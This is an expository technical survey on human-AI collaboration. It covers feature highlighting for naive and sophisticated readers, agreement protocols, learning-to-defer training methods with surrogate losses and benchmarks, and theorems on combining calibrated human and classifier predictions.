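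Guo and Spiess distinguish two kinds of reader. A *naive* reader takes the features at face value and fills in the rest with her best guess. A *sophisticated* reader knows the algorithm's rule for selecting features and also draws conclusions from which ones the algorithm chose.

One of their examples works as a house listing. A house has a garage (1) or none (0), and the nearest station is 0 or 9 kilometres away. All four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm may show one feature. Suppose it shows the garage when the two numbers have an odd sum and the distance when the sum is even:

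| Garage | Distance | Feature shown | Sophisticated reader infers | Naive reader guesses | Naive reader's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | garage: 1 | distance 0 | distance 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 0 | 9 | garage: 0 | distance 9 | distance 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 0 | 0 | distance: 0 | garage 0 | garage 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 9 | distance: 9 | garage 1 | garage 0.5 | 0.25 |

The sophisticated reader always works out both numbers, but the naive reader has an average error of 10.25. If the algorithm always showed the distance, the naive reader's error would be only 0.25. The rule that is perfect for the sophisticated reader makes the naive reader's error 41 times larger than it needs to be, and this ratio grows without limit as the longer distance increases.

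Designing for a naive reader can also leave a sophisticated reader with avoidable error. If each feature is either 0 or 9, always showing the same one is optimal for the naive reader and leaves her with an error of 20.25. The sophisticated reader has the same error under that rule, but a suitable code would reduce hers to zero. If her beliefs about the data and the rule are correct, though, she never does worse on average than a naive reader under the same rule, so designing for the naive reader limits the error for both.

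### Hidden codes and clustering

Finding the best rule for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard, even if every feature is 0 or 1 and the algorithm may show only one feature. Guo and Spiess prove this by a reduction from *2-means clustering*, the problem of splitting points into two groups to minimize the total squared distance from each point to its group's average.

Each point becomes a case whose first two features are 0 and whose other features encode a serial number. The reader guesses the point, and her loss is the squared distance between her guess and the true point. With *d* features, the algorithm has 2*d* + 1 messages, since it can show any one feature with either value, or show nothing. The reduction adds 2*d* − 1 special cases, each with its own correct action and a huge penalty for any other, so each needs a message to itself.

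That leaves two messages for all the original points, "feature 1 is 0" and "feature 2 is 0". Both are true of every point, so a naive reader can't use them to tell the points apart. A sophisticated reader learns from the message which of two groups the point belongs to, and her best guess is that group's average, so finding the best highlighting rule means finding the best clustering of the points into two groups.

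If the reader is naive, the algorithm can handle each case separately. It tries every set of up to *k* features, works out how the reader would respond to each, and keeps the set with the lowest loss. This takes polynomial time for any fixed *k*, provided the reader's response is easy to compute. With 43 features, there are 13,288 sets of up to three features and about 2.7 billion sets of up to ten. If the reader is sophisticated, the algorithm can't handle cases separately, because assigning a message to one case changes what that message means for all the others.

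### Which facts to show about a home

Guo and Spiess tested highlighting on survey data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. They simulated a naive reader who estimates a home's value and its other characteristics from the features shown. Half of the loss comes from the error in the value, and a loss of 1 corresponds to showing nothing. The algorithm could show any of 43 features but not the value itself. The table compares greedy methods that choose one list for all homes with greedy methods that choose a list for each home:

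| Features shown | Loss, same list for all homes | Loss, separate list for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Ten well-chosen features gave a lower loss than all 43. When the greedy method could stop as soon as the next feature would raise the loss, it showed a median of 25 features and reached a loss of 0.132.

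True information can mislead a naive reader. Suppose a patient has disease A, disease B or neither, each with probability 1/3. A doctor who knows nothing else estimates 1/3 for each disease, so her squared error for a healthy patient is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. If the algorithm tells her only that this patient doesn't have A, her estimate for B rises to 1/2 and her error rises to 1/4.

The housing figures probably overstate how well the method works. The algorithm was given each home's reported value and chose the features that led the reader towards it. For a home of unknown value, it would have to rely on a prediction.

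The gain from sophistication also depended on how well the readers' statistical model fit the data. On artificial homes drawn from that model, taking the algorithm's choices into account reduced the loss with three features from 0.271 to 0.229. On the real homes, which did not fit the model exactly, the same reasoning raised the loss from 0.249 to 0.264.

### Talking until the estimates are close

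In the designs so far, the AI sends one message and the person decides. They could instead exchange estimates until they agree, meaning that their estimates are close to each other, whether or not either is right. This differs from the theorems on halfspaces, where exact and weak agreement describe how well a classifier and a deferral rule fit a dataset.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two reasoners can't knowingly disagree if they are *Bayesian*, meaning that they update their probabilities correctly on everything they learn, and start from the same probabilities, called a common prior. If their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. The theorem doesn't limit how long it takes for the estimates to become common knowledge.

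Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), found such a limit. If a doctor and a model who meet Aumann's conditions take turns announcing their current estimates of a probability, they come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. The bound is the same however much the two of them know.

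The proof follows the average squared estimate. Suppose the model announces *a* and the doctor updates her estimate to *b*. Her new estimate takes account of the model's, so over all the cases in which the model announces *a*, *b* averages out to *a*. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[b^2]-\mathbb{E}[a^2]=\mathbb{E}[(b-a)^2].$$

As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side exceeds δε², so each message raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². Since estimates never exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

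Aaronson shows that two-bit messages are enough. Each party reports only whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to what an onlooker would estimate from the conversation alone. This increases the number of messages by at most a constant factor.

Computing the messages is much harder. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets parties with limited computing power imitate ideal reasoners so well that nobody reading the conversation could tell the difference. The number of steps doesn't depend on how much the parties know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical. It also assumes that each party can draw random samples of the situations consistent with its knowledge. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* that this sampling may itself be hard.

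Two parties can agree without having combined their information. Suppose the doctor sees the result of one coin flip, the model is given the result of another, and a patient is ill exactly when the two results differ. Both estimate a 50% chance of illness, so they agree at once, although the two results together would show whether the patient is ill. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists two questions that Aaronson's result leaves open: when parties can agree with efficient computation, and when the estimate they agree on is close to correct.

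### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

Collina and colleagues obtain the same bound on the length of the conversation without assuming ideal reasoners or a common prior. In their model, the doctor and the AI discuss one patient each day and learn the outcome afterwards. Both must satisfy *conversation calibration*. For example, across all the days when, at a given point in the conversation, the doctor put the chance of illness at 30% and the AI replied 70%, 70% of the patients must turn out to be ill. The doctor's replies must pass the same test.

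Calibration lets the parties use their disagreements to reduce the average error. On the days in this example, replacing 30% with 70% lowers the average squared error by (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16. If the parties still differ by more than ε on at least a share δ of all days, the next round lowers the average error by more than δε². The error can't fall below zero, so over a long enough period they agree within 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a share δ of days. On the days when they agree within that many rounds, their final predictions are more accurate on average than either party's first ones.

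A computer can efficiently meet the AI's side of the condition, at least approximately. The method starts each conversation with the prediction of any existing model, then uses past conversations and outcomes to keep its later replies calibrated. Its corrections need to account only for its own current answer and the doctor's latest one, not the whole conversation.

The condition on the doctor is an assumption about people that is much weaker than perfect rationality, but a doctor who ignores the AI will usually violate it. Suppose she puts the chance of illness at 30% whatever the AI tells her, and the AI has information she lacks. Then more than 30% of her patients will be ill on days when the AI gave a high number, and fewer than 30% on days when it gave a low one.

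Collina and colleagues also let the parties name treatments instead of probabilities. The parties agree when each considers the other's suggestion within ε of the best treatment. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 when ε and δ are both 0.1, however many outcomes the doctor has to consider. For *n* parties exchanging estimates, the bound is 2*n*/(ε²δ) rounds, provided one party and each of the others are calibrated with respect to each other.

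### Many parties and many questions

Some conversations have to be long, however fast the computers are. In Aaronson's example, a doctor and a model each have one number and want to estimate the average of the two. To agree within ε, each needs the other's number to about that precision, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) bits from each side. By the same counting argument, *M* unrelated pairs of numbers take about *M* times as many bits.

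*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want. In this framework, *N* people and AI systems have to agree approximately on *M* objectives, without needing a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a lower bound on the communication required. With enough parties or objectives, the overhead is large no matter how much computing power the parties have or how rational they are. Unlike the NP-hardness results, this bound would still hold if P = NP, because it counts the information the parties have to exchange.

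Nayebi also considers parties with limited computing power who learn from samples. If there are very many possible situations, a limited sample will contain too few of the rare ones in which mistakes do the most harm. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating human oversight on safety-critical situations instead of spreading it evenly.

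## How do practical training methods cope, and how well do they work?

No fast algorithm can guarantee a good pair of halfspaces, even when a perfect pair exists. An exact search finds the best pair but may take too long, while a fast method may return a poor pair without any warning.

### An exact search

Mozannar and colleagues wrote the training problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each film *i*, $r_i$ is 1 if the system defers the film and $t_i$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong about it. Both are unknown. The data supply $e_i$, which is 1 if the radiologist is wrong. The number of errors is then

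$$\sum_i \big[(1-r_i)\,t_i + r_i e_i\big].$$

The first term multiplies two unknowns, which a linear program doesn't allow. But $r_i$ and $t_i$ can only be 0 or 1, so

$$(1-r_i)\,t_i = \max(0,\; t_i - r_i).$$

Both sides are 1 when the classifier is wrong and keeps the film, and 0 otherwise. A linear program can represent the maximum with one more variable, $\varphi_i$, which must be at least 0 and at least $t_i - r_i$. Minimising the sum of $\varphi_i + r_i e_i$ pushes each $\varphi_i$ down to the larger of these two lower bounds.

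The remaining constraints connect these variables to the two halfspaces. Let *M* and *R* be the weights of the classifier and the deferral rule, and write the label $y_i$ as 1 or −1. Using the same constants *K* and γ for both halfspaces, the constraints are:

$$\begin{aligned}
K\,t_i &\ge \gamma - y_i\,M^\top x_i\\
R^\top x_i &\le K\,r_i - \gamma\,(1-r_i)\\
R^\top x_i &\ge \gamma\,r_i - K\,(1-r_i)
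\end{aligned}$$

If the classifier is wrong about a film, $y_i M^\top x_i$ is negative, so $t_i$ must be 1. The deferral score must lie between γ and *K* if $r_i$ is 1, and between −*K* and −γ if $r_i$ is 0.

This formulation assumes that the best pair gives every film scores that are at least a margin γ away from zero and not too large for *K*. The exact margin needn't be known, and the published code sets γ to 0.00001. But γ can't be zero, because then all the deferral weights could be zero too, and the solver could choose which films to defer one by one, without any boundary.

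With *n* films and *d* features, the program has 2*n* binary variables, *n* + 2*d* continuous ones and 4*n* constraints. A thousand films need 2,000 binary variables. To avoid trying all 2<sup>2000</sup> combinations, a solver first allows fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program whose optimum is a lower bound on the error. It then fixes variables step by step and drops any branch whose bound is no better than the error of the best pair found so far.

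The first lower bound is almost uninformative, because the fractional program has almost no error on any dataset when every weight is zero and every $t_i$ and $r_i$ is about γ/*K*. On realizable data, the solver can stop as soon as it finds a perfect pair. On noisy data, it also has to prove that no better pair exists, which can take much longer.

Mozannar and colleagues timed the program on realizable synthetic data. It always reached zero training error, and the number of training cases was the main bottleneck. Run time also grew with the number of features until there were about as many features as cases, then fell because a perfect fit became easier to find.

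We can also add linear constraints to the MILP. To limit the radiologist's workload to a share $\beta$ of the films, we require the $r_i$ to add up to at most $\beta n$. For fairness, Mozannar and colleagues require the average of $\varphi_i + r_i e_i$ to be equal in two demographic groups.

As printed, the fairness constraint makes the program minimise the higher of the two groups' error rates, which is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't force the rates to be equal. Each $\varphi_i$ has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the solver can record errors that the system doesn't make. If the true error rates are 4% and 10%, it can record 10% for both groups and satisfy the constraint. Equal rates would require further constraints that hold each $\varphi_i$ to its exact value.

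### What a consistent loss guarantees

Larger datasets and neural networks need gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision, so the system error stays the same and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Researchers minimise a smooth surrogate loss instead.

These jumps are why gradient descent needs a surrogate loss, but they don't explain why learning to defer is computationally hard. The error of a single halfspace jumps in the same way, and linear programming still fits one to realizable data quickly. Papers on surrogate losses nevertheless often attribute the difficulty of minimising the system error to the jumps.

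Most of these systems compute a score for each label and one for deferring, then choose the option with the highest score. During training, a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Write $p_y$ for the share of the true label and $p_\perp$ for the share of deferring. The loss that Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020 is

$$-\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[h=y]\,\log p_\perp.$$

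This loss is *consistent*, meaning that minimising it on unlimited data gives the ideal deferral system if the scores can be any functions of the features. This guarantee does not apply when the scores must come from a restricted class, such as linear functions. For restricted classes, a loss is *realizable consistent* if, whenever some system in the class makes no errors, minimising the loss over the class also gives a system that makes no errors.

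Mozannar and colleagues designed a loss with this property, RealizableSurrogate:

$$L_{RS} = -2\log_2\big(p_y + \mathbb{1}[h=y]\,p_\perp\big)$$

Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the shares are 1/8 for "pneumonia", 1/4 for "no pneumonia" and 5/8 for deferring, so the system defers the film to the radiologist. If she is right, the loss is −2 log₂(1/8 + 5/8) = 0.83. If she is wrong, it is −2 log₂(1/8) = 6.

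When she is right, only the sum of the shares for "pneumonia" and deferring matters, so the classifier doesn't need to classify the film correctly if the system defers it. The 2020 loss, also in base 2, is 3.68 for these shares and falls to 2.83 if both become 3/8. The 2020 loss therefore penalises a classifier for doing poorly on deferred films, even though the system never uses its answers there.

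An example from Mozannar and colleagues' proofs shows the damage this can do. Suppose there are four kinds of film and three possible diagnoses, and the model can raise each of its four scores on only one kind of film, all by the same amount:

| Kind | Share of films | Diagnosis | Human | Perfect system | Rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | 0 | right | defers | answers 0 |
| B | 25% | 1 | wrong | answers 1 | answers 1 |
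| C | 12.5% | 0 | wrong | answers 0 | guesses |
| D | 25% | 2 | wrong | answers 2 | answers 2 |

The rival raises the scores for diagnosis 0 and for deferring on the same films, those of kind A, so it has no score left to raise on films of kind C. The perfect system's 2020 loss is never below 1.76, while the rival's approaches 1.00 as the scores grow. Minimising this loss therefore favours the rival, which is wrong on about 8% of films. The RealizableSurrogate loss approaches 0 for the perfect system and 0.5 for the rival.

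In the general proof, whenever the system is wrong, the correct options have a combined share of at most 2/3, so the loss on that case is at least 1.17. The average loss is therefore never below the system error. If a perfect system exists, multiplying all its scores by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as we like, so the minimum is zero, and a system that attains it makes no errors.

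### Why the new loss can't be convex

A loss is jointly convex if averaging the weights of two systems never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Standard algorithms can minimise such a loss in polynomial time. RealizableSurrogate isn't jointly convex, as the earlier three-case dataset shows. One perfect pair defers only (−1, 3), and its mirror image defers only (3, −1). If we average their weights, the result keeps all three cases and answers 1 each time, so it gets two wrong. When the scores are large, RealizableSurrogate is close to zero for both perfect pairs but at least 2/3 for their average.

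A less symmetrical loss might avoid this problem on three cases, but Mozannar and colleagues point out that a jointly convex loss with a guarantee for linear systems would contradict their hardness theorem. Suppose such a loss were easy to compute, never below the system error, and close to zero for some system whenever a perfect pair exists. A fast algorithm could then find a system whose loss, and therefore error, is below 0.49, which would imply NP = RP.

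With linear scores, the system defers only when the deferral score is higher than both label scores, so the deferral rule is an intersection of two halfspaces. The argument still holds because Khot and Saket's theorem applies to functions of any fixed number of halfspaces.

Gradient descent on RealizableSurrogate can therefore get stuck in the worst case, but it reached zero training error in Mozannar and colleagues' experiments on realizable data with linear scores. They generated those data from random halfspaces, so the hard tables from the proofs were unlikely to appear.

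### One loss with both guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't determine whether RealizableSurrogate is also consistent in the older sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong, in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved in 2024 that it is. They placed it in a family of losses,

$$c\,\Psi(p_y) + (1-c)\,\Psi(p_y+p_\perp),$$

where *c* is the cost of deferring the case, between 0 and 1, and Ψ is a decreasing function. If *c* is 1 when the human is wrong and 0 when she is right, Ψ(*t*) = −log *t* gives RealizableSurrogate up to a constant factor.

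They also bounded the extra system error that imperfect minimisation can cause. If the scores can be any functions and the loss is within *s* of its minimum, the system error is within $\sqrt{2s}$ of the best possible for the logarithmic version, and within 3*s* for Ψ(*t*) = 1 − *t* with two labels. With *s* = 0.02, these limits are 20 and 6 percentage points. For the second version, both guarantees also hold with other costs, such as a fee for each consultation.

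In 2025 Mao and colleagues extended the family to several experts. In that setting, their proof of realizable consistency still covers 1 − *t* but excludes the logarithm. They also studied systems that fix the classifier first and then learn whom to ask. When there are more than two options, counting the classifier as one, they prove realizable consistency only under the assumption that at most one option is right on any given case. This is a strong assumption, because competent doctors often agree.

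All these theorems describe the *minimiser*, the system with the lowest loss, and none of them limits the time needed to find it. For linear scores, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What its optimum guarantees | Finding the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| MILP | the fewest training errors | can take exponential time |
| 2020 loss | the ideal system, but only if the scores can be any functions | fast, because the loss is convex |
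| RealizableSurrogate | the same, and no errors if some system in the class makes none | no fast method always works unless NP = RP |

### When more experts make training worse

Training can also go badly with a consistent loss. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) found that adding experts can make the classifier underfit, meaning it fails to learn patterns it could have learned. The usual extension of the 2020 loss adds one term for each expert who is right.

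*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at the optimum, each share is the true probability divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' chances of being right. Suppose the classifier's best label is 90% likely to be correct and each expert has an 80% chance of being right. With one expert, the label's share is 50% and the expert's is 44%. With nine experts, the label's share is 11.0% and each expert's is 9.8%. The ranking is still correct, but a small error in the scores is now enough to reverse it.

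As a remedy, *When More Experts Hurt* proposes a loss called PiCCE, which rewards only one correct expert per case. Montreuil and colleagues point out that gradient descent then lowers the scores of the other correct experts. An expert whose score starts slightly lower may never catch up. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, the model trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases where she and another expert were both right.

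Their own method keeps the tasks apart. One part of the model estimates the probability of each label, and a separate yes/no estimate for each expert gives the chance that she is right. The system then picks the highest number. They compared the methods on small photographs in ten classes, with simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped:

| Method | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts |
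|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| 2020 loss, extended | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| 2025 loss with Ψ(*t*) = 1 − *t* | 70.3% | 70.3% |

The last row shows that the result of training can be far from the minimiser that the theorems describe. This loss has both consistency guarantees, but the classifier it produced was right on only about 10% of the photographs, no better than guessing. Montreuil and colleagues explain that the loss's gradient almost vanishes when the model gives the correct options a small share, so training barely corrects the model. The same loss did slightly better than older ones in Mao and colleagues' own tests, which used two experts who knew different classes.

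The differences were much smaller with real people's answers to similar photographs. The separate estimates reached 96.2% with 5, 10 or 20 human answers per photograph, while the other deferral methods reached 94.6% to 96.0%.

### Comparing confidence

One of the simplest baselines, which Mozannar and colleagues credit to Raghu and colleagues (2019), trains two models separately. The first is a classifier trained on all the data, and the second predicts whether the human is right. The system defers when the human's estimated chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. Both models are trained with ordinary supervised learning, so the credit assignment problem doesn't arise.

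If both estimates are exact, the comparison gives the ideal deferral system, but linear models may be unable to produce exact estimates. In the earlier five-row dataset, for example, the human always answers 0 and only one row, (1, 1), has label 1.

Logistic regression, the standard way to estimate probabilities from linear scores, estimates a 20% chance of label 1 for every row. It can't do better, because (1, 1) is the midpoint of the other two points, which are equally common. It also estimates an 80% chance that the human is right on every row. The system therefore answers 0 on every row, whether the classifier or the human decides, and its error is 1/5, the same as the alternating method's on these data.

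### The benchmark on synthetic data

Mozannar and colleagues compared seven trainable methods, and the MILP where it applied, on synthetic and real data. On each dataset, they trained every method with the same learning rate and number of training rounds, repeated each run on five random splits, and kept the version with the best system accuracy on validation data.

For the synthetic data, they drew two random halfspaces to serve as the best classifier and deferral rule. In one noisy version with 1,000 training cases, the human was wrong on 10% of the cases meant for her and 40% of the rest. On the classifier's side, a tenth of the labels were random. Even the best pair would be wrong 7.5% of the time on new cases:

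| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Best possible pair | 7.5% |
| MILP | 11.2% |
| RealizableSurrogate | 17.8% |
| Best older method (2020 loss) | 21.4% |

Exact search was therefore clearly better on noisy data. If the solver ran to completion, no other pair of halfspaces could have had a lower training error, so the MILP's remaining 3.7 points came from limited data.

In Mozannar and colleagues' summary of results on realizable data, an older method called *mixture of experts* had a test accuracy of 99.2%, RealizableSurrogate had 97.9%, and the other five were between 87.0% and 91.8%. This contradicts their statement that the MILP and RealizableSurrogate came close to zero error while all other methods failed.

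The mixture-of-experts method from Madras and colleagues weights the losses of the classifier and the human by the probability that each will decide. Its loss is also realizable-consistent and non-convex, so its success here fits the theory. It did much worse on another noisy synthetic dataset, where it was 77.4% accurate, compared with 87.9% for RealizableSurrogate.

### The benchmark on real data

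The gaps are mostly small on real data. The table gives system accuracy on new cases. "Older surrogate" is the better of the 2020 loss and a 2022 alternative, and "threshold" is a method that defers whenever the classifier's confidence falls below one fixed level:

| Task | RealizableSurrogate, adjusted | Older surrogate | Confidence comparison | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 67.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
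| Small photographs | 96.9% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 91.9% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Noisy photographs, level 80 | 91.2% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Noisy photographs, level 95 | 86.5% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| Noisy photographs, level 110 | 80.2% | 79.1% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| Noisy photographs, level 125 | 75.5% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
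| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

RealizableSurrogate scored between 0.7 percentage points below and 1.2 points above confidence comparison. The plain threshold had the highest accuracy on four of the nine tasks. On two further X-ray tasks, no method produced a team better than the human alone.

The version of RealizableSurrogate in this table also differs from the one in the theorem. Mozannar and colleagues added a second term that rewards the classifier for being right on every case, including deferred ones, and used validation data to set the term's weight. This gives the classifier more examples to learn from, but the loss is no longer realizable-consistent.

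Joint training helps more when the classifier is too weak to learn everything. In one test, a small neural network sorted photographs into ten classes with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. The network did best by concentrating on the classes the expert didn't know. RealizableSurrogate reached 79.5% accuracy and the older surrogates up to 78.6%, compared with 62.1% for confidence comparison.

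Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying confidence comparison first. They suggest the MILP, carefully tuned to avoid overfitting, for small datasets where linear models are suitable, and RealizableSurrogate when the model's capacity is limited.

In their 2024 paper, Mao and colleagues reran three of the real tasks with six surrogate losses, including RealizableSurrogate. The best and worst average accuracies differed by 0.6 percentage points on hate speech, 0.8 on reoffending and 0.6 on small photographs. Accuracy often varied as much between repeated runs of a single method. The share of cases left to humans varied more. On the small photographs, the classifier decided 64% to 77% of cases itself, depending on the loss.

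### Training less, or not at all

Many organisations already have a classifier that they can't afford to retrain. They can keep it fixed and learn only when to defer, which removes the credit assignment problem but also the chance to adapt the classifier to the human. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) trains a single score for this purpose. The score compares how typical a case is of those the classifier handles well with how typical it is of those the expert handles well. The operator can change how often the system defers just by moving a threshold. In the experiments, the method was competitive with common baselines and held up better when the datasets were corrupted in various ways.

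The method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) defers to experts without training a deferral rule. It uses conformal prediction to list the plausible labels for each case. If only one label is listed, the system uses it; otherwise, it picks the expert with the best record of telling the listed labels apart. For a photograph that may show a cat or a dog, it checks each expert's past accuracy on cats and dogs and ignores mistakes about ships.

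They compared this with trained methods on small photographs and on images of skin lesions. These are the results for one of the three classifiers they tested, alongside the most accurate trained method:

| | Photographs, no deferral training | Photographs, trained | Skin lesions, no deferral training | Skin lesions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 99.6% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| Cases sent to experts | 49% | 100% | 39% | 15% |
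| Labels needed from each expert | 1,500 | 50,000 | 840 | 8,000 |
| Set-up or training time | 12 seconds | 29 minutes | 4 seconds | 13 minutes |

The times for the untrained method exclude the time spent training the classifier. The skin-lesion experts and the experts' answers on the training photographs were simulated.

Bary and colleagues assume that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same label. With only two labels, every ambiguous list contains both, so the system sends every ambiguous film to the radiologist with the best overall record, even if the film is blurry and another radiologist is better at blurry films.

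A system can also keep learning while it is in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that updates linear scores after every case. The available experts can change over time, and the only feedback is whether the chosen option was right. Over *T* cases, the extra loss compared with the best fixed set of scores grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero.

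Each update is a quick gradient step on a convex loss. This is consistent with the hardness theorem because the guarantee assumes that one set of linear scores can achieve the same average loss as choosing the best scores separately for every case. The hard tables violate this assumption because the best choice for one case conflicts with the best choice for another.

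## How much of the difficulty comes from missing information instead of missing computing power?

With unlimited computing power, a hospital could find the pair of halfspaces with the fewest training errors. The pair might still fail on new patients if the radiologist has read too few of the training films. If she and the classifier each have only part of the evidence, even a perfect deferral rule can leave some of that evidence unused, because the rule only chooses between their two answers.

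### Two calibrated opinions

Suppose the radiologist and the classifier each give a probability of pneumonia, and both are *calibrated*. This means, for example, that of the films the radiologist gives an 80% probability, 80% do show pneumonia. The hospital could average the two probabilities and answer "pneumonia" when the average is above 50%. It could also follow the more confident prediction, meaning the one further from 50%. With two predictors, both methods give the same answer, apart from ties.

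Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such method is safe. They consider every fixed rule that turns the predictors' probabilities into an answer of 0 or 1. A rule is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate predictor, for every distribution of cases and every set of calibrated predictors. The theorem states that a reliable rule must always follow the same predictor, rounding its probability to 0 or 1, whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. (If that predictor's probability is exactly 1/2, the rule must give the same answer every time, but it can be either one.)

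The recipe in their proof gives the following example with 32 films:

| Number of films | Truth | Radiologist | Classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 25% | 52.5%, wrong |
| 12 | pneumonia | 80% | 100% | 90%, right |
| 1 | pneumonia | 100% | 25% | 62.5%, right |
| 3 | healthy | 25% | 80% | 52.5%, wrong |
| 12 | pneumonia | 100% | 80% | 90%, right |
| 1 | pneumonia | 25% | 100% | 62.5%, right |

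The radiologist is calibrated. She gives 15 films an 80% chance of showing pneumonia, and 12 of them do. She gives four films a 25% chance, and one of them does. She says 100% only when the patient has pneumonia. The classifier is also calibrated, since its numbers mirror hers. Each alone gets four of the 32 films wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. Averaging their predictions gets six wrong, an error rate of 18.75%.

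In this hospital, a patient with one reading of 80% and one of 25% is always healthy, so anyone who knew that could classify all 32 films correctly. But in another hospital, patients with the same two readings could all have pneumonia. Suppose a second hospital has four pneumonia films that the radiologist puts at 80% and the classifier at 25%, one healthy film with readings of 80% and 0%, and twelve healthy films with readings of 0% and 25%. Both predictors are still calibrated, and averaging now makes no mistakes. A doctor who applied the first hospital's rule here would miss all four pneumonia patients. No amount of computation on the two probabilities can determine which hospital a film came from.

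The theorem makes an exception for predictions of 0% or 100%. These are always right if the predictor is calibrated, so they can safely override other predictions. A 95% prediction can't safely do so, because it may be wrong much more than 5% of the time when another predictor disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and the other overrule only obvious mistakes.

The result applies to yes/no labels when the loss is the number of errors. If the loss is instead the squared error of the predicted probability, averaging the predictions is never worse than using the worst predictor.

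The theorem does not apply to a trained deferral rule, because the training data show how the human's answers relate to the labels on particular kinds of film. Comparing confidence is also safe if the system correctly estimates, from the same features, how likely the classifier and the human each are to be right. This does not cover the radiologist's own confidence, which may depend on records that the classifier lacks.

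### When few films have a human reading

Learning how a classifier's predictions relate to a radiologist's requires films with both a diagnosis and a reading by the radiologist who will receive the deferred cases. A hospital might have 100,000 films with diagnoses but only 1,000 that she has read. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* uses data like these to compare joint training with staged training, which fits the classifier first and then the deferral rule.

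Staged training can lose accuracy even with unlimited data, as the paper's earlier lower bound of 1/(*V* + 1) shows. By the same theorem, for suitably chosen classes of rules, the extra error is at most the VC dimension of the deferral rules divided by the VC dimension of the classifiers. If those dimensions are 5 and 100, staged training adds at most 5 percentage points of error. A very flexible classifier gains less from adapting to the human. In a test on small photographs, the advantage of joint training shrank as the network grew.

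Staged training has an advantage when human readings are scarce, because it can fit the classifier to all the diagnosed films. Joint training, as the paper defines it, can use only the 1,000 with a human reading. If the best possible classifier is in the allowed class, the error bound for staged training includes a penalty for the classifier's complexity that shrinks as the number of diagnosed films grows. In the bound for joint training, this penalty shrinks only with the number of films that have a human reading. For halfspaces, the penalty is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of films, so a hundred times as many films make it about ten times smaller.

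These bounds are upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that staged training is better. But staged training was more accurate than joint training on the photographs when few of them had human answers. Starting joint training from a classifier fitted to all the labels narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The computationally easier method can therefore be more accurate too.

Staged training still has to learn the deferral rule from the 1,000 films. For an extra error of at most ε, the bounds for both methods require on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/ε) human readings.

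The hospital can reduce this number by choosing which films the radiologist reads. Suppose she misreads all the films blurrier than some unknown threshold and no others. The hospital can sort 1,000 films by blur, ask her to read the middle one, check her answer against the diagnosis, and discard the half that can't contain the threshold. Repeating this finds the threshold in about ten readings.

The paper's algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements, extends this idea. It keeps track of every pattern of human error that fits the readings so far and requests new readings only for films on which those patterns differ. It then uses one of the remaining patterns to fill in whether the human would be right on the other films, and searches for a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors on the completed data. The number of human readings grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε), where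 ε is the permitted error. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the number of readings, while the bound for randomly chosen films grows more than 10,000-fold.

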